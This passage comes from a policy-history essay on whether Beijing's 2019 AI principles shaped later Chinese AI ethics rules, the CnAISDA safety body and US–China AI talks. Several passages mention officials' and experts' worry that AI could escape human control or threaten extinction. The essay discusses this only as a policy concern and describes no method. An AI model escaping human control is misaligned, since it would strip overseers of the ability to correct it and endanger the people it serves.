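The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's official explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), mentions neither BAAI nor the Governance Principles. It traces the measures to the 2022 policy, the 2023 rules and a party meeting in July 2024. Wei Yiming, an expert quoted in Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), likewise described the measures as an extension of the existing system for ethics in science and technology.

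The wording of the measures does point back to the ministry committee. Five of the six subjects of review match basic requirements of the 2021 Ethical Norms, and the Norms cite the Governance Principles. The Beijing AI Principles may therefore have indirectly influenced that wording, if the committee borrowed from them.

The measures are easy to confuse with the Guidelines for Ethical Security of AI Applications 1.0, a separate document that China's cybersecurity standards committee released on 19 May 2026. Barbara Li's column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, calls the new guidelines "AI ethics guidelines". The measures set up a procedure for reviewing research and development, while the guidelines give developers, service providers and users more general instructions, including on human oversight in fields such as finance and health care.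 The guidelines also cover AI agents and humanoid robots.

Li called the guidelines the first comprehensive guidance on ethics across the whole life of an AI system, but the Ethical Norms had already stated the same aim in 2021. Most of the guidelines' nine principles resemble those in the measures. One, "agile governance", is also the title of the last of the ministry committee's Governance Principles, so here too the recognisable wording comes from that committee.

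### Would the rules have come anyway?

China had planned to write such rules before BAAI existed. The 2017 AI plan called for a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025 and a comprehensive system by 2030. As MERICS noted, it also called for an ethical framework for human-machine collaboration and codes of conduct for people who design AI products. The Governance Principles and Ethical Norms appear to carry out that plan, and the Norms' preface describes them this way.

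BAAI was also one of several organisations writing about AI ethics. A 2018 white paper on AI standards, translated by DigiChina, includes a section on safety, ethics and privacy. MERICS lists principles from Tencent and Megvii and white papers from CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry. Six days after BAAI released its principles, an industry alliance published its own draft pledge. According to DigiChina, the alliance had more than 250 members, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were among the leading ones. CAICT is more clearly connected to the 2026 measures than BAAI is, because its parent ministry led the work on them and CAICT is helping to write the supporting standards.

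*China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) attributes Chinese policy on AI ethics to a fairly stable group of people from government, universities and companies, "actively cultivated and led by government actors". The ministry committee fits this description well. This explanation allows for some influence from BAAI. Members of such a group share ideas before publishing them, so the order of publication reveals little about where the ideas began. Zeng could have contributed a good deal, but within limits set by the party-state, as MERICS observed of Chinese scholars generally.

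The clause on general AI and superintelligence is the most useful test, because it was the least ordinary part of BAAI's text and any influence on the state's rules should be easiest to see there. The committee removed the clause's key terms within weeks. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* report of October 2023 found that Chinese labs had been issuing ethics principles since 2018, but that these were fairly general and did not specifically address the safety of frontier models. It also found that China's regulatory tools were not yet being used against frontier AI risk, though they could be. The 2026 measures contain no special category for the most capable models, and cover them only if they are highly autonomous or fall into another high-risk group.

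Official interest in these dangers has grown since then. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI. But Chinese and foreign experts had been discussing that risk widely since 2023, so a sentence in the 2019 principles is unlikely to have caused the growing interest.

The case for influence therefore depends mostly on what happened in the spring of 2019, when Zeng and Huang belonged to both BAAI and the committee. BAAI published its text first, but a committee draft from before 25 May, or a detailed account by Xue or Zeng of how the members worked, could show whether its ideas also came first.

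## Did the centre and its principles matter for international AI safety dialogue?

When BAAI released the principles in May 2019, Zeng told Xinhua that they reflected "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". A dialogue followed, and Zeng took part in much of it. How much the principles or the centre contributed is less clear, because Zeng often appeared abroad under other affiliations and Chinese experts had several other ways to join the same discussions.

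### The 2020 paper with Cambridge

BAAI's clearest contribution to this dialogue was academic. In July 2019 researchers from Britain, China, Hong Kong and Japan met for a workshop on trust between cultures. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) draws on the workshop's discussions to explain why Europe and North America find it hard to cooperate with East Asia on AI. The paper argues for cooperation, and Zeng was one of its five authors, so it is not an outside assessment of the participants' efforts.

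The paper mainly argues that misunderstandings, relative to real disagreements about values, damage trust more than people often suppose. For example, Western commentators had often described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, but the scholars the paper cites describe separate schemes, many of them aimed at fraud and local corruption. The paper also presents the Beijing AI Principles as evidence of common ground, because their lines on privacy, dignity and fairness resemble those in other codes. Zeng, who co-wrote the paper, had drafted those lines, so this was partly self-citation. The paper concedes that cultures may interpret the same principle differently.

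Even where values conflict, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought people could accept the same practical rule for different reasons. For example, both Western philosophy and Buddhism can support human rights. One critic had objected that rules agreed in this way may be too "thin" to mean much. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a rule is sturdier if several traditions can justify it. On persuading governments, they pointed to expert networks that had helped bring about nuclear arms control and the protection of the ozone layer. They recommended translating key documents, exchanging researchers and planning joint research.

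The examples show that some Western beliefs about China were wrong, but not that such errors do more harm than rivalry between states. The paper itself says it is unclear how far such alliances can influence China, the United States and the largest companies. The American restrictions on BAAI in 2025 fit its thesis poorly, because US officials gave a military reason for them that better translation would not have removed.

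In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Gabbott called the paper "fairly remarkable" but said it had received surprisingly little attention beyond specialists. Gabbott was sympathetic to its argument, but added that China's surveillance of minorities showed how far the country was from fully honouring the Beijing AI Principles.

The partnership with Cambridge continued. *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023), a notice on the website of Zeng's other centre, describes a series of workshops that ran from 2019 to 2022 with Cambridge's support. The speakers in 2022 came from seven countries, including Brazil, Malaysia, Russia and South Africa. One was Danit Gal, who had written the fullest defence of the principles two years earlier. Gal's participation shows that some of the principles' assessors and authors belonged to the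 same small network, though it does not discredit Gal's essay.

### Zeng's later roles

In May 2023 Zeng signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Two months later Zeng briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first formal meeting on AI. A note in Singer and colleagues' Carnegie paper dates this meeting to 18 October 2023, but that must be a mistake. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview posted the day before the meeting, gives the date as 18 July. The United Nations press release, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, has the same meeting number as the Carnegie note and names Britain's foreign secretary as the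 council's president for July.

According to that press release, Zeng said that current AI systems process information without real understanding, so people cannot trust them as responsible agents in making decisions. Zeng saw a risk of human extinction in the near term, because people had found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and in the long term, because they had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. Zeng asked the council to consider a working group on AI, and wanted the UN to play the central role in governing the technology.

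This statement addressed the same subject as the 2019 clause on superintelligence, but much more bluntly. It was an expert's opinion, not China's official position. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the same meeting that AI was a double-edged sword. The United Nations summary of his speech mentions the 2017 AI plan, but not extinction or superintelligence.

Zeng was not there on BAAI's behalf either. The press release gives Zeng's affiliation as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Philippine News Agency's *UN holds first-ever talks on artificial intelligence* adds that Zeng co-directs a China-UK research centre on AI ethics.

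Zeng also served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI and on the expert panel advising the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In late 2025 Zeng and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, the first author of the 2020 paper, led a report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted forum. They had by then worked together for more than five years.

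The principles may have helped make Zeng known abroad, since foreign journalists quoted them and named him as their spokesman. But he was also an established researcher and sat on the science ministry's committee, and either could have led to the same invitations.

### The Carnegie study of CnAISDA

The Carnegie study of CnAISDA is the most detailed account of how such experts influenced China's approach. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They argue that a few well-connected experts took ideas about AI safety from international discussions and adapted them to Chinese politics.

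In their account, a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. The subject became respectable in 2023, when prominent Chinese experts signed the extinction statement and Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at that summit, and several Chinese experts said at BAAI's annual conference in June 2024 that they wanted one too. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role of national institute, until CnAISDA's launch in Paris in February 2025 settled the matter.

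In June 2024 Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and in September he showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The second name is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so Zeng probably knew of the plans for CnAISDA, or was helping to make them, five months before its launch. Zeng also came to lead Beijing-AISI, which Singer and colleagues compare to an AI safety institute for the city. It appears to test Chinese models for safety.

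Even so, the national body formed around Tsinghua University, which provides its address and telephone number. Of the four people the study profiles as having helped to build CnAISDA, only Zeng is from outside Tsinghua. The others are Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's committee, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award. BAAI is a member of CnAISDA, but the study discusses BAAI's conference and model evaluations, not its ethics centre.

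Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year, has more than 100 staff and tests advanced models itself.

After Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, the same three authors wrote *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* for AI Frontiers. They called CnAISDA "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", although an official from China's main economic planning agency had by then confirmed that the government backed it. Chinese companies had renewed a set of safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, but DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, was missing from the second round.

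The order of events fits the study's thesis but does not prove that the experts changed what China's leaders think. The study claims only that a speech by President Xi suggests the group "may be influencing" the leadership, and it leaves the group's effect on domestic policy as an open question. If many of the interviewees were members of the group, the interviews may also overstate its importance, since people tend to overrate their own influence. Elmgren and Guest had also written *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, so agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation.

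### Does the study credit the 2019 principles?

The main text of the Carnegie study does not mention the Beijing AI Principles. A lack of interest in early documents does not explain the omission, because the text does mention another set of AI principles from 2019. Fu Ying led the drafting of that set, which called for AI to be safe and controllable.

Singer and colleagues write that concern about catastrophic risk "first surfaced significantly" in Chinese policy in 2021, when the Ethical Norms called for AI to stay under human control. On wording alone, 2021 looks late, since BAAI and the science ministry's committee both raised the risks of more advanced AI in 2019.

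But Singer and colleagues were trying to establish when policymakers took notice, and a sentence from a research institute is weak evidence of that. They found that even after 2021, officials were mainly concerned with keeping politically sensitive content out of AI output. The 2019 clause fits better at the start of their account, as a public sign of the worries that a few scientists already had. It shows that Chinese experts knew of these dangers before the British summit, but not that the clause helped to bring about CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues give much more weight to the international events of 2023.

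In their 2020 paper, Zeng and the Cambridge researchers hoped that international networks of experts could influence governments. Singer and colleagues' study offers some support for this, as it describes something similar happening in China. So far, this has produced a body for talking to foreigners but no binding limits on advanced AI.

### Is Chinese concern about AI safety sincere?

Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, and its senior programme manager, Kwan Yee Ng, made an optimistic case for international coordination in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast from Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation. According to the podcast's summary, China's government and AI researchers know the risks and are working on them, so coordination is "quite possible". Ng criticised influential commentators for describing AI as a zero-sum contest and claiming that China was unlikely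 to act. Both speakers knew the international discussions at first hand, since Ng helped to write the International AI Safety Report and Tse belonged to a network that the UN advisory body consulted, but they also had a professional interest in the success of those discussions.

China has usually preferred to discuss international AI safety at the UN. Zeng argued for a central UN role in 2023, and the document that CnAISDA presented at its launch also supported one. That document included a role for national AI safety institutes in sharing good practice, which Singer and colleagues took as a sign that China was willing to talk outside the UN as well.

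Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt China's motives. One suspicion is that China talks about safety to improve its international standing. Singer and colleagues partly agree, since they think the government supports CnAISDA mostly to gain a part in global discussions. A harsher suspicion is that Chinese warnings are meant to slow rivals down while China catches up. Other reservations do not assume deceit. MERICS advised Europeans in 2021 to engage with caution, and Wang of the Jamestown Foundation objected that Beijing's declarations promote a state-centred model of governance.

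The main reply to the charge of deceit is that many of the warnings are addressed to Chinese audiences. In July 2024 Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that if people do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". AI Frontiers describes that conference as almost exclusively domestic before 2025. In April 2025 the party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary of the session included the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges".

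Official technical guidance now also raises the subject. In September 2026, National Technical Committee 260, China's cybersecurity standards body, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which includes "preventing loss of control" among its five principles. Its preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people should be alert to the possibility that its progress will escape their prediction and control. The document has an English version, but much of it is practical guidance for those who develop, deploy and use AI, so it seems unlikely that it was written to deceive foreigners.

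This does not mean that safety comes first, since the same framework calls innovation and development the "first priority". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. That view is far less alarmed than those of Yao and Zeng, who talk of extinction. The suspicion about standing is also well founded in CnAISDA's case, because its website is only in English and it has no domestic duties.

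However, Singer and colleagues considered the experts' concern authentic even though they doubted the party's. Zeng's record supports their view of the experts. Zeng was the lead drafter of the principles, which raised superintelligence in 2019, four years before the subject brought Chinese scientists invitations to summits. The principles were meant partly for foreign readers, so a wish for recognition may have played a part, but a drafter who wanted only recognition could have left superintelligence out, as most codes of the time did.

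### The US–China talks of 2026

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues saw limited prospects for American and Chinese cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported an argument for such talks that does not depend on Chinese sincerity. Former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

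China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi visited the United States later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would take place in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

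The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name is not a reference to BAAI's clause. Xinhua's report uses the term "artificial intelligence".

Neither Berkowitz nor Xinhua connects the talks with Zeng, BAAI or the 2019 principles. This is only weak evidence against a connection, because short news reports rarely cover such origins. A more likely forerunner is an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. R. David Edelman had spent seven years in it when he appeared on Brookings' podcast *From Geneva*, released in July 2026, so it began at about the time that BAAI released its principles. It was probably one of the talks that Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has long held with American think tanks. Brookings remained involved after the governments' agreement,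 and in October its experts were discussing how the official dialogue could work in practice, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

These unofficial talks brought Americans and Chinese together on security, while BAAI's best-documented partnership was with Cambridge and dealt with ethics. The talks may still have had little effect on the decision to open official ones. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials before the September summit, and trade negotiations provided the setting for the first dialogue. By then, BAAI was poorly placed to help. The American restrictions of 2025 do not forbid non-commercial contact with it, but AI Frontiers predicted that they would discourage exchanges because their exact limits are unclear.
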